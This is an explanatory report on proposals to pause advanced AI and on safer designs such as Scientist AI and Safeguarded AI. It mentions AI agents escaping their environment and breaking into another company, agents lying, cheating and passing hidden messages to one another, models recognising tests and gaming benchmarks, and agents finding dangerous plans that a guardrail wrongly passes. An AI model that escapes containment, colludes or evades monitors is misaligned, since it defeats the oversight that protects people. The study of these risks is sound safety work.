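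Trahan has since revised it. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer in December 2026, compares the revision with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and with the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Schiff's bill would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It is the closest of the three to a pause because it would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

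The draft appears to be the one in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), which Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office published on 19 November. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had already released her own principles for regulation, including a federal role in testing.

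| Proposal | What triggers it | What would end the halt | Sponsors | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Developing superintelligence or other advanced AI | Safety rules from a new department, but nothing for superintelligence | Sanders, Casar | Introduced in September 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act (US) | A dangerous model, or capabilities growing too fast | No general halt | Apparently Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Discussion draft |
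| MONITOR Act (US) | A plan to release an advanced model | Approval of that model | Schiff | Not passed |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | A model that officials judge dangerous | No general halt | Obernolte and Trahan in July, Trahan for the revision | Not passed |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | Work towards superintelligence, including automated AI research | Nothing | Alex Sobel | Introduced in September 2026, government opposed |

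The bills that check one model at a time avoid the question of when to end a general halt. A developer whose model failed could come back with a safer one, which gives developers an incentive to invent something safer. But these bills, like the conditional treaty, depend on officials recognising a dangerous model while under pressure from a company that has already spent heavily on training it.

### The British bill

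Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the British bill on 8 September. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, wrote it. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* points out that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support.

ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage British security because it can overpower or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Anyone who deliberately worked towards such a system, or recklessly risked creating one, could go to prison for life. A court could fine a company £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and would normally have to order the model's weights destroyed.

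ControlAI would also regulate the steps that lead to superintelligence, since nobody can test a system before it exists. Large suppliers of computing power would have to keep a register of their customers. Developers would have to take precautions, such as filtering their training data, to avoid improving a model's ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology. Automated AI research would carry the same criminal penalties as building superintelligence. Inspectors could enter a company's premises and test its models without letting the company watch.

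Under ControlAI's proposal, a developer charged with deliberately working towards superintelligence could not defend itself by showing that it meant to produce benefits or had followed a voluntary safety code. When judging recklessness, a court would count precautions against creating a superintelligence in a developer's favour, but not precautions for managing one. The proposal therefore makes no exception for a company that promises to build a safe superintelligence.

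For less powerful AI, the draft counts a restricted ability only if a system can use it "independently", without meaningful human direction. It forbids automated research only when the AI shapes the aims or methods of the work and no person has approved them before each important stage. A system that answered scientists' questions and never acted by itself, like Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, might well be legal. But the ban would take effect three months after the bill became law, whether or not anyone had built such a system.

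The ban has no end date either. Ministers could issue emergency orders against particular developers for up to six months at a time, and would have to explain each renewal to Parliament. The Home Secretary would have to pursue a worldwide ban and hold a ministerial meeting on it at least twice a year. Work done entirely abroad would not be an offence.

More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 11 September asking him to back the bill, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. They also asked him to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government was considering narrower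 measures against risks to national security.

Ministers had explained their thinking in January, when peers called for an international moratorium. Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, reports that the technology minister Liz Lloyd thought Britain could best protect itself by becoming a world leader in developing and deploying AI. This resembles Trump's argument, although Britain has far less chance of leading. Neither Lloyd nor Trump asked for a safer technology as a condition of a ban. They may have had no reason to, because politicians who think more AI will make their country safer aren't looking for a way to make a pause practical.

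Sobel answers that nobody can own a superintelligence. Writing for PoliticsHome, he called it "a threat actor in its own right", as dangerous to the country that built it as to everyone else. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, bases a diplomatic strategy on the same idea. It argues that no state has an interest in a technology nobody can control, so Britain should ban it at home and then gather a coalition of states to ban it globally. As in the game-theory models, this argument would persuade only governments that already believe the danger is that great.

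Sobel also chairs Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. Six days after he introduced the ban, the committee called for a single AI regulator with real powers in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). Sobel stressed there that regulation should be proportionate and aimed at the riskiest uses. A cross-party committee can probably agree on these proposals more easily than on a ban. The House of Commons was due to hold its first chamber debate on regulating advanced AI on 19 November, according to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026).

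### What voters tell pollsters

The British and American publics seem much readier to back a pause than their governments. In January 2025 YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI. Sixty percent favoured outlawing the development of AI that is smarter than humans, and 87 percent backed a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64 percent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 percent wanted fast development without regulation.

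Both organisations campaign for a ban, so a survey from a group with different aims is a useful check. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology, and Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults in 2025. They asked respondents to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed.

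Gallup's question mentions only a vague downside. Respondents did not have to weigh the safety rules against a delayed cure or a Chinese lead in AI, and keeping rules is much less drastic than stopping development. None of these questions mentioned a safer substitute, so the answers can't show whether offering one would win more support. A pollster could test this by describing the same pause to two random groups and telling only one of them that a safer kind of AI would remain available. The surveys were also done before the summer of 2026, and opinions may have changed since OpenAI's agents broke into another company.

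People who agree on a pause may also want it for different reasons. Axios noted that Sanders and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon have both opposed data centres. Leicht lists job losses, the environment and the power of technology companies among the worries that unite such people. A voter who fears for her job would have no reason to end a pause once AI became safe. A safer AI that did her work equally well might look worse to her, because it would remove the safety argument for a pause. An alternative designed to reassure governments could therefore lose some of the pause's current supporters.

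### Who has to prove what

Many supporters of a halt think the demand for an alternative gets the burden of proof backwards. A company that wants to sell a medicine has to show the regulator that it works and is safe enough. If the company can't, the regulator can refuse approval without having to offer a better medicine. The physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, wants AI treated the same way. Stuart Russell often compares AI with nuclear reactors, whose operators have to show that a serious accident is extremely unlikely before switching one on. Casar made the same argument to reporters, saying that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry".

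Governments have seriously considered such a rule before. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, before the political mood turned against regulation. A speaker in the January 2026 Lords debate supported a similar rule. More than 100 British parliamentarians back a ControlAI campaign whose proposals include safety demonstrations before deployment, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

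This is a strong argument on grounds of fairness. People who impose a risk on others should have to justify it, and those others don't owe them another way to make money. But while drug companies know how to run a clinical trial, AI developers have no accepted way to prove that a superintelligence would be safe, so the same rule would in practice be a ban of unknown length.

Simple statistics show how hard the proof would be. If a model completes *n* independent test tasks without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A developer would therefore need about 30,000 trials without an escape attempt to show that a model tries to escape its sandbox on fewer than one task in 10,000. That is feasible, but the result holds only for tasks like those in the test, and only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. To show that a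 risk is as small as one catastrophe in 100,000 years, a developer could not rely on trials and would need a safety case like those for nuclear reactors.

A regulator can refuse permission without having an alternative, but the refusal might push companies to look for one, as the Clean Air Act pushed carmakers.

Nuclear power also shows that a strict burden of proof can last. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved no new reactors for construction between 1978 and 2012. Rising costs and weak demand were important reasons, and the country could tolerate the gap because it had other ways to generate electricity. Regulators didn't have to provide those alternatives, but the existence of coal plants probably made it easier for them to be strict.

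Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, thinks AI already has a safer alternative. In *Stop!* (2026), he asks researchers to stop building general superintelligence and AI that improves itself. He accepts that advanced AI will save lives, but argues that specialised systems can do this without dangerous general abilities. His examples are self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He expects some short-term economic pain from stopping, but points out that people have barely begun to use the models they already have.

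This is a more modest claim than saying no alternative is needed, because Ralston offers one that already exists. That alternative suits a government that wants some assurance about medicine and growth, and nobody has to wait for a research programme to succeed. It would not satisfy investors who have paid for data centres expecting far more capable models. One reader doubted that researchers would stop voluntarily, saying "abstinence has a very spotty track record", and asked whether regulation could provide a managed way forward. Ralston does call for a verifiable international agreement, which would require more than individual researchers choosing to stop.

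Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, has a different objection to waiting. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), he urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". But the AI Futures Project published its plan on the assumption that a crisis will probably have to come first. Events in the months after the Hugging Face break-in partly support both views. Sanders cited the attack when he announced his proposed ban, and lawmakers put forward several strong proposals that autumn. But neither government adopted a ban, so anyone relying on a crisis to build support for one has to hope for a worse crisis that people can still recover from.

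### Could asking for a pause make things worse?

Leicht thinks that even people who care only about preventing catastrophe should oppose asking for a pause. He wrote in response to Sanders's bill for a data-centre moratorium in the spring. He argues that ideas that appeal to both the far left and the far right rarely become law, because moderates control the deciding votes and distrust ideas with that mix of supporters. He expects moderates to condemn a pause because doing so is an easy way to show that they aren't against technology. Two Democratic senators, Mark Warner and John Fetterman, attacked the moratorium within hours, and Leicht quotes the words "idiocy" and "China First" from their criticism.

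A coalition large enough to win might be worse, because people worried about catastrophe would be among its weakest members and their priorities would be dropped first in bargaining. Leicht imagines a law that makes it harder to release AI but leaves companies free to develop it internally. Such a law is a serious worry after the Hugging Face incident.

Campaigners often reply that a radical demand makes moderate ones look reasonable. Leicht answered that this works only if moderates want a milder version of the same thing, and in March he saw none who did. By December, Schiff, Trahan, Cantwell and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act had all proposed some federal control over frontier models, which undercuts that part of his argument. The ban bills may not have prompted these proposals, because the summer's incidents would have worried these lawmakers anyway. Still, demands for a pause have not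 yet poisoned the debate as he feared.

Leicht's own plan starts with transparency, safety reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Independent assessors would then check whether companies keep their promises, and governments would pass targeted laws to fix whatever the assessors found. He thinks this could be in place within months or years. The plan has a much better chance of passing than a ban, but it depends on the assessors finding the dangerous problems while there is still time to legislate.

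A safer technology would not solve most of the problems Leicht describes, such as the difficulty of negotiating a treaty and keeping a coalition together. But it might help persuade moderates, who he says look for ways to maximise AI's benefits while minimising its risks. A politician who could point to a working substitute would find it easier to support a halt without seeming hostile to technology.

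### Would a milder request have done better?

California's SB 1047 tested how much opposition a mild measure attracts. The bill, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors, be able to shut their models down, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill would have let development continue. OpenAI and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic judged that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

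Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and he worried that it would hold back innovation. He didn't object that the bill offered no substitute for the models it restricted, but he had little reason to, since the bill would have left them on the market.

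Pause supporters can take the defeat of SB 1047 as proof that asking for less doesn't win over the industry. Their critics can reply that if such a mild bill failed in California, a ban has no hope in Congress. One governor's veto can't settle the matter, especially as the legislature had passed the bill comfortably. Later state bills are better evidence. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that several moved away from liability and towards transparency, partly in response to the controversy. Newsom signed one of them, SB 53, a year after his veto, so a smaller request did succeed, but only after legislators had removed the duty to hold back a dangerous model.

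The White House spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI and trying to override state safety laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes a remarkable change in federal politics after April 2026, when Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. Officials changed their minds after learning that a model could be dangerous, even though no one had shown them a safer one.

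## Which safer alternatives have been proposed, and what has been shown?

If a government ordered a halt and a developer asked to continue with a different kind of AI, officials would have to tell whether it was a real alternative or ordinary AI with a new label. Four tests would cover most of what they need to know: whether the system is safer than what developers do now, whether it is useful enough for people to accept it in place of frontier models, whether anyone can afford to build and run it, and whether outsiders can check all this without taking the developer's word.

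Researchers have proposed at least four safer alternatives: Scientist AI, Safeguarded AI, tool AI and cognitive emulation. Nobody seems to have published an experiment showing that a general-purpose system of any of these kinds is safer than an ordinary model of similar ability. The evidence so far is mostly mathematics, plus experience with much narrower systems.

### How safe are current methods?

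To apply the first test, officials need to know how dangerous today's AI is. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the most detailed attempts by a company to answer that question. Anthropic argued that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low. It judged a severe hidden misalignment affecting everything a model does "very unlikely", but thought its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had such a flaw. Its argument therefore depends heavily on the flaw being absent. One limit Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

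Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument in an October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable of causing a catastrophe, and less because of alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

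Safety that comes from limited ability disappears as models improve. An alternative would therefore have to stay safe at levels of ability where present methods may fail, not just match the safety record of the July 2026 models. Nobody can yet compare the two approaches at those levels.

METR's work also shows how much outsiders can check today. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. METR had much wider access for its later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Even people who had seen that evidence could interpret much of it in more than one way. In a companion piece, METR's *Review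 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too soon to talk about "verifying" and "auditing" because researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but their training may have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks without making them safer. The fourth test is therefore as important as the first, since a regulator who can't measure the danger of ordinary AI will also struggle to confirm that an alternative is safer.

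### Scientist AI: predicting without wanting

Bengio's design starts from his view that ordinary training can give a network goals nobody chose. In a September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he places that summer's incidents in a longer history of AI systems behaving in unintended ways. LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal in 2025, wants to remove the cause instead of correcting the behaviour afterwards.

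LawZero's Scientist AI would keep large neural networks and most of the usual training data, but the network would learn to estimate how likely a statement is to be true instead of predicting the next piece of text. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and makes a formal case for its safety.

First, software would rewrite the raw training text as statements and mark each one as either an established fact or a claim that somebody made. Facts include direct measurements, the results of computations and proven theorems. Nearly everything else would be recorded as something a particular source said on a particular date. For example, if a Flat Earth Society web page said that the Earth accelerates upwards, the network would learn only that the society made this claim in 2025.

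The network, which LawZero calls the Predictor, then learns to explain these records. When someone makes a claim, the possible explanations must include that the claim is true, and might include that the speaker was mistaken or stood to gain from it. Ideally, the Predictor's answer is the Bayesian posterior, the probability reached by starting with a broad range of possible explanations and adjusting the probability of each according to how well it fits the evidence.

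In an invented example, one new drug in five works, and companies announce success for 95 percent of the drugs that work and 60 percent of those that don't. After a company announces success, the probability that its drug works is 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.48), or about 28 percent. If a trial then records a good result, which happens with 80 percent of working drugs and 5 percent of useless ones, the probability rises to about 86 percent. A model that had learned only to imitate press releases would sound just as confident before the trial as after it.

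For harder questions, a component called the Explainer would generate intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the Predictor would assign each a probability. People could read these statements to see how the system reached its answer.

The most important rule is that developers must never reward the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. Suppose a system forecasts that a bank will fail, customers who read the forecast withdraw their money, and the bank fails. The forecast looks accurate, and a system rewarded for such outcomes could learn to score well by causing what it predicts. LawZero would therefore train each Predictor on a fixed set of data. Developers could not choose between two versions by comparing how their published forecasts turned out, although they could add those outcomes to the data for a later model. The Predictor could still forecast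 the effects of its own answers, but its training would not favour one effect over another.

### A guardrail first, then an agent

LawZero wants to use Scientist AI first as a guardrail on other companies' agents, because stopping a harmful action requires only a good prediction that it will be harmful. Before an agent acts, the guardrail would estimate the chance of a particular harm with and without the action. The safety case measures the difference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. If blocking the action leaves a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm and allowing it raises the chance to 1 in 1,000, the log-odds rise by about 2.3. The guardrail would block the action if its threshold were 2, but allow it if the threshold were 3. People would have to choose the threshold and which harms to ask about.

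Companies already use ordinary language models as monitors, but Bengio does not trust these models to be honest. A more honest monitor would help only if companies switched it on, and OpenAI had not switched on a monitor before the Hugging Face break-in.

A predictor alone wouldn't meet customers' demand for agents. Bengio told Wiblin in April that he had extended the design to provide them. A program would use the Predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal and how likely it is to remain safe, then choose an action that scores well on both. Bengio believes that similar mathematics can guarantee the safety of an agent trained this way. Because one network would make both estimates, he doesn't expect the agent to learn to trick the guardrail, as a separately trained agent might.

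The published safety case does not cover agents built on the Predictor, and there is reason to think they would be harder to make safe. An agent searches through many possible plans and keeps the one that looks best, so it tends to find dangerous plans that the guardrail wrongly passes. Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes one dangerous plan in 10,000. A person who asks about three dangerous plans will almost certainly get three warnings. But an agent that considers a million plans, 10,000 of them dangerous, will on average find one dangerous plan that the guardrail passes. If that plan is the quickest way to reach the goal, the agent will probably choose it.

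### What the safety case proves

Bengio and colleagues ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would carry more than an accepted level of risk even behind its guardrail. Their main result is a simple inequality:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If all possible Predictors were grouped by how well they score in training, *R* would be the largest share of dangerous ones in any group, before training has favoured some networks over others. *C* measures how much training might favour dangerous Predictors over safe ones with similar scores. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. With the same *R* but a *C* of one billion, the inequality would give no protection. The case therefore depends on both numbers being small.

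The argument about *R* is that serious harm requires coordination. To help a dangerous plan, the Predictor would have to understate the danger on many separate questions and keep its answers consistent. If the plan involved 20 questions, and a randomly chosen network got each one wrong one time in ten, it would get all 20 wrong only once in 10²⁰ attempts. The argument about *C* is that training never rewards harmful consequences, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident.

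The sum for 20 questions assumes that the errors are independent, which is open to doubt. If a single hidden goal inside the network affected all the answers, they would go wrong together. *R* would then depend on how common such goals are among networks that score well, which is what people worried about misalignment wanted to know in the first place. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a goal-directed process might form without anybody rewarding it. They reply that it would either show up in the Explainer's readable reasoning or cause coordinated errors, which the training objective penalises. That reply is reasonable, but nobody seems to have measured *R* or *C* for a real network.

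The argument depends on several other conditions. The marking software must reliably separate facts from claims, but the safety case only lists what it must do, without giving a finished algorithm. The network must learn to judge facts in areas such as politics, where nearly all the data are claims. The data must not have been chosen to steer the result, and developers need enough computing power to get close to the ideal answer.

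LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes its conclusion as "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". If the assumptions hold, this is true for the danger the case addresses, a predictor with hidden goals. The case doesn't cover people misusing an honest Predictor, isolated honest mistakes, questions designed to fool it, or several Predictors working together. It also can't guarantee that the data contain enough information to recognise a new danger. For example, before May 2026, an honest guardrail might have assigned a very low probability to agents passing messages to one another through a software store.

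Bengio now considers deliberate misuse more likely than an accidental loss of control. He told Wiblin that a small group could use a technically safe superintelligence to build a dictatorship, and that only international agreements could prevent this.

LawZero has proposed two kinds of experiment. In the first, it would train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the second, it would fine-tune existing open-weight models to behave more like Scientist AI. Fine-tuning is quicker, but it gives up the mathematical guarantee, which requires a network that did not start out as an ordinary language model. Neither seems to have produced published results. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

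Those experiments could answer some questions at fairly low cost. Outsiders could collect 1,000 statements to which a small model gave a probability of 10 percent and check whether about 100 were true. They could also test whether the model did better than an ordinary one on subjects where most people are wrong. Good results would show that the method produces honest answers to ordinary questions. They would be much weaker evidence that a far more capable Predictor would stay honest when asked whether to block a catastrophe.

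### Safeguarded AI: a proof for each job

LawZero is trying to build a network that people can trust. Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI instead assumes that they can't trust the network and requires a proof about whatever it produces.

Experts, perhaps with help from AI, first write a mathematical model of the setting in which the product will work. They add a safety specification, which defines the harm precisely and sets a limit on its probability. A powerful AI, locked in a secure container, then designs the product and writes a proof that, in the model, the chance of harm stays below the limit. A simple program checks the proof line by line. A system that Dalrymple calls the gatekeeper guards the container's exit and releases the product only if the proof is valid.

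This works because finding a proof can be extremely hard while checking one is mechanical, much as anyone can check a completed sudoku. The checking program can be short enough for people to inspect all of it, so they don't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof. If the AI tried to slip in a false step, the checker would reject the proof.

Suppose the product is a controller for an electricity grid. It sets the power supplied by batteries and standby generators from second to second, and the specification allows at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of a blackout each year. In the model, 20 large power stations each fail without warning twice a year, independently, and the grid takes ten minutes to recover from a failure.

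If the controller keeps enough power in reserve to cover one failure, there is a blackout whenever a second station fails within ten minutes of the first. The stations fail 40 times a year in total, and after each failure the other 19 stations go on failing at a combined rate of 38 times a year. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the expected number of blackouts a year is

40 × 38 × (10 / 525,600) ≈ 0.029.

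That is one blackout every 35 years or so, which is nearly 300 times the limit. No valid proof can exist, and the gatekeeper rejects the controller. If the controller instead keeps enough in reserve for two failures, a blackout requires three within ten minutes:

½ × 40 × 38 × 36 × (10 / 525,600)² ≈ 0.00001.

The chance is now about 1 in 100,000 a year, ten times better than the specification requires, and the gatekeeper lets the controller through.

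But suppose that once in 50 years, on average, a storm or a fault in shared software knocks out three stations at once. The real chance of a blackout is then about 2 percent a year, 200 times the limit. The proof is valid, but it assumes that stations fail independently, which isn't true of the grid the controller is running.

Britain had a blackout of this kind on 9 August 2019. Lightning struck a power line, and a large wind farm and a gas-fired power station failed at almost the same time. Many small generators also disconnected automatically. The grid had about 1,000 megawatts of backup power but lost almost 1,900 megawatts of generation, and more than a million customers were cut off. A model that treated the failures as unrelated would have assigned that combination an extremely low probability.

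The real risk can be as high as the proven limit plus the chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters. If that chance is 1 in 100, lowering the proven limit from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million makes almost no difference. Engineers can reduce this risk by requiring a proof that holds for a range of models, including some in which stations fail together, though the controller will then need more reserve power. They can also compare the grid's behaviour with the model's predictions and switch to a simpler backup controller when the two diverge. This works better against slow changes than against a blackout that develops in seconds.

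"Serious harm" from a system that advises doctors or designs proteins is harder to define than a blackout. Proving a new protein harmless would require a model of what it does in every human body, which biologists don't have. If AI helps write the models, people also have to check that it hasn't left out anything important. A proof about electricity also doesn't cover the computer on which the powerful AI designs the controller. A gatekeeper is only useful if everything has to pass through it, and OpenAI's agents escaped through a part of their surroundings that nobody had thought of as an exit.

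Engineers have shown that proofs of this general type can work for software. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does exactly what its specification requires. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code, took around 20 person-years and assumed that the hardware worked correctly. AI can now do much of the proof writing, so the old objection that proofs take too much work is weaker. Getting the model right is still slow, because people have to find out how real power stations fail. There seems to be no published case of an AI designing a controller for a national grid with a proof like the one above, and the British programme has since changed direction.

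### Tool AI and cognitive emulation

Both designs so far need new technology, whereas the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, mostly wants to restrict how developers combine existing abilities. *Keep the Future Human* (2025) distinguishes intelligence, generality and autonomy. AlphaFold and self-driving cars, Ralston's examples, lack generality, while a chatbot can discuss almost anything but lacks autonomy because it only responds to prompts. Aguirre thinks the danger lies in systems that are strong in all three properties, so he argues that a highly capable tool should never be both general and autonomous. He would make safety requirements stricter for systems that combine more of the properties, and would forbid any training run above 10²⁷ operations until countries agreed to lift the limit.

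Much of this already passes the tests. Narrow tools exist, people pay for them, and an inspector can confirm that a protein model doesn't write computer viruses. General chatbots are the weak point, because a short program can turn one into an agent by feeding its answers back to it and letting it run commands. Autonomy therefore depends partly on how people use a model, and a regulator who approved a tool could not be sure that it would remain one, especially if anyone could download the weights.

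Users also have a strong reason to remove the limit. If a task takes 500 steps and a person needs 30 seconds to approve each one, approving them all takes more than four hours. Many people would start approving steps without reading them, and the system would then be acting autonomously in practice. Frontier models already combine all three properties, so Aguirre's rule would now take away products that people use, which makes it harder to adopt than an earlier ban would have been.

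Conjecture, a London start-up, proposed cognitive emulation in 2023. Its founders, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, wanted AI that reasons in steps a person could take and follow, so that its designers know beforehand what it can and can't do. A system for preparing tax returns might use one component to read receipts, another to choose the relevant rule and another to do the arithmetic, and keep a readable record of the data they exchange. Language models could handle small steps, but no single network would do the whole job.

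If Conjecture's proposal worked, outsiders could check the resulting system more easily than any current frontier model. But a readable record does not prove that a network reached its answer the way the record describes, and every language model inside the system brings back some of the opacity the design is meant to remove. Human-like reasoning isn't a firm limit on ability either, since a million fast copies of a competent engineer could do things no single engineer can. The proposal was an outline, and there seems to be no published test showing that a system of this kind stays within its intended limits.

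### Applying the four tests

| Proposal | Safer than current methods? | Useful enough? | Affordable? | Checkable by outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | Plausible for hidden goals, untested | Probably as a guardrail, unknown as an agent | Small trials yes, a frontier-scale model would cost billions | The mathematics is public, but inspectors would need to see the training |
| Safeguarded AI | Yes, where the model of the setting is accurate | For some engineering jobs, not for general assistants | Each new setting needs its own model | The proof completely, the model only by experts in the field |
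| Tool AI | Yes for narrow tools, less clearly for general ones | For much of science and medicine, not for work that needs agents | Yes, much of it exists | Narrowness easily, autonomy with difficulty |
| Cognitive emulation | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, and probably slower to run | Easier in principle, but untested |

Of the proposed alternatives, Scientist AI has the largest gap between what it might achieve and what anyone has shown. Bengio thinks it could reason better than ordinary models, because a system that learns the causes of things should cope better with unfamiliar situations. Wiblin doubted this, because AI companies would presumably be investing heavily in the approach if he were right. Bengio answered that they were concentrating on small improvements to their existing methods, and that he had not yet published the mathematics. He has since published it, so the companies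 can now assess it.

The fourth test may be the hardest for Scientist AI, because it could give the same answer as an ordinary chatbot and differ in how its developers had trained it. A regulator would need to see the data and training records to know whether a company had secretly rewarded its "Predictor" for results. Companies guard such details most closely, as METR found when it tried to publish what it had learned at Anthropic. By contrast, anyone with the model and the checker can confirm a proof from Safeguarded AI without learning how the AI that wrote it works.

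A regulator could reasonably approve narrow tools today. It could also approve grid controllers with safety proofs once engineers have tested the models behind those proofs against real failures. Neither would replace the general-purpose agents that a pause would take away. A Scientist AI guardrail might make those agents safer, but it would be added to frontier AI rather than replace it, so companies could use it as another argument for continuing development.

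## Could a safer alternative arrive too late?

In November 2025 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) cancelled a central part of its Safeguarded AI programme because ordinary AI models were improving faster than expected. David Dalrymple, who designed the programme, now thinks its methods will come too late for their original purpose of letting countries agree to hold back superintelligence. Some of his reasons apply to any alternative that takes years to build.

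### ARIA's change of course

ARIA had set aside £18 million of the programme's £59 million to train frontier models to write the mathematical descriptions, proofs and controllers that Dalrymple's method requires.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. Shortly before applications closed, he told colleagues he would probably choose none of the teams, because he now expected ordinary models to gain many of the necessary abilities "soon by default". ARIA's technology chief asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" They did, and the money went to the programme's mathematical tools instead.

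If general models learn to write proofs anyway, a programme that needs proofs can spend less and perhaps finish sooner, so this first reason doesn't mean the alternative was late.

The second reason is more damaging. Nora Ammann, who took over Dalrymple's programme, wrote in its revised thesis in May 2026 that timely international consensus on the gatekeeper had become less likely. Better models make a gatekeeper easier to build, but they don't give governments a reason to require one. The programme, which ends in 2027, now aims to make society more resilient by helping AI write software that comes with proofs that it is secure. One of Dalrymple's examples is a firewall for the internet connections that power grids and water systems use.

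Dalrymple's old programme also dropped a planned round of funding for demonstrations of AI in uses such as managing the electricity grid. The demonstrations were meant to show a much safer way of providing AI than a general-purpose chatbot. Companies have most reason to want a safer alternative when they can't sell their most dangerous models openly. The plan had allowed for the possibility that companies would not put those models on open sale, but they did, so the demonstrations had lost much of their commercial appeal before anyone built them. A law restricting such sales would restore that appeal.

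### How Dalrymple changed his mind

Early in 2025 Dalrymple told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that a successful programme could make it rational for countries to hold off superintelligence for about 12 years. In July 2026, by then an adviser to the programme, he said in *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that when he first described his approach in 2022 he had expected it to take five to ten years, which meant 2027 to 2032. He still thought the engineering could work, but he now thought that timeline was too late, because the method would already have to be ready to keep dangerous superintelligence from being deployed.

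His plan had assumed that every country with enough computing power to be dangerous would agree to use AI safely. He gave two reasons for no longer expecting that. First, China is trying to build its own machines for making advanced chips, and whether or not it succeeds, its leaders have enough reason to expect success that a slowdown appeals to them less. Second, alignment seems to be going well enough that each government has less to fear from its own AI than from a rival that secretly breaks the agreement.

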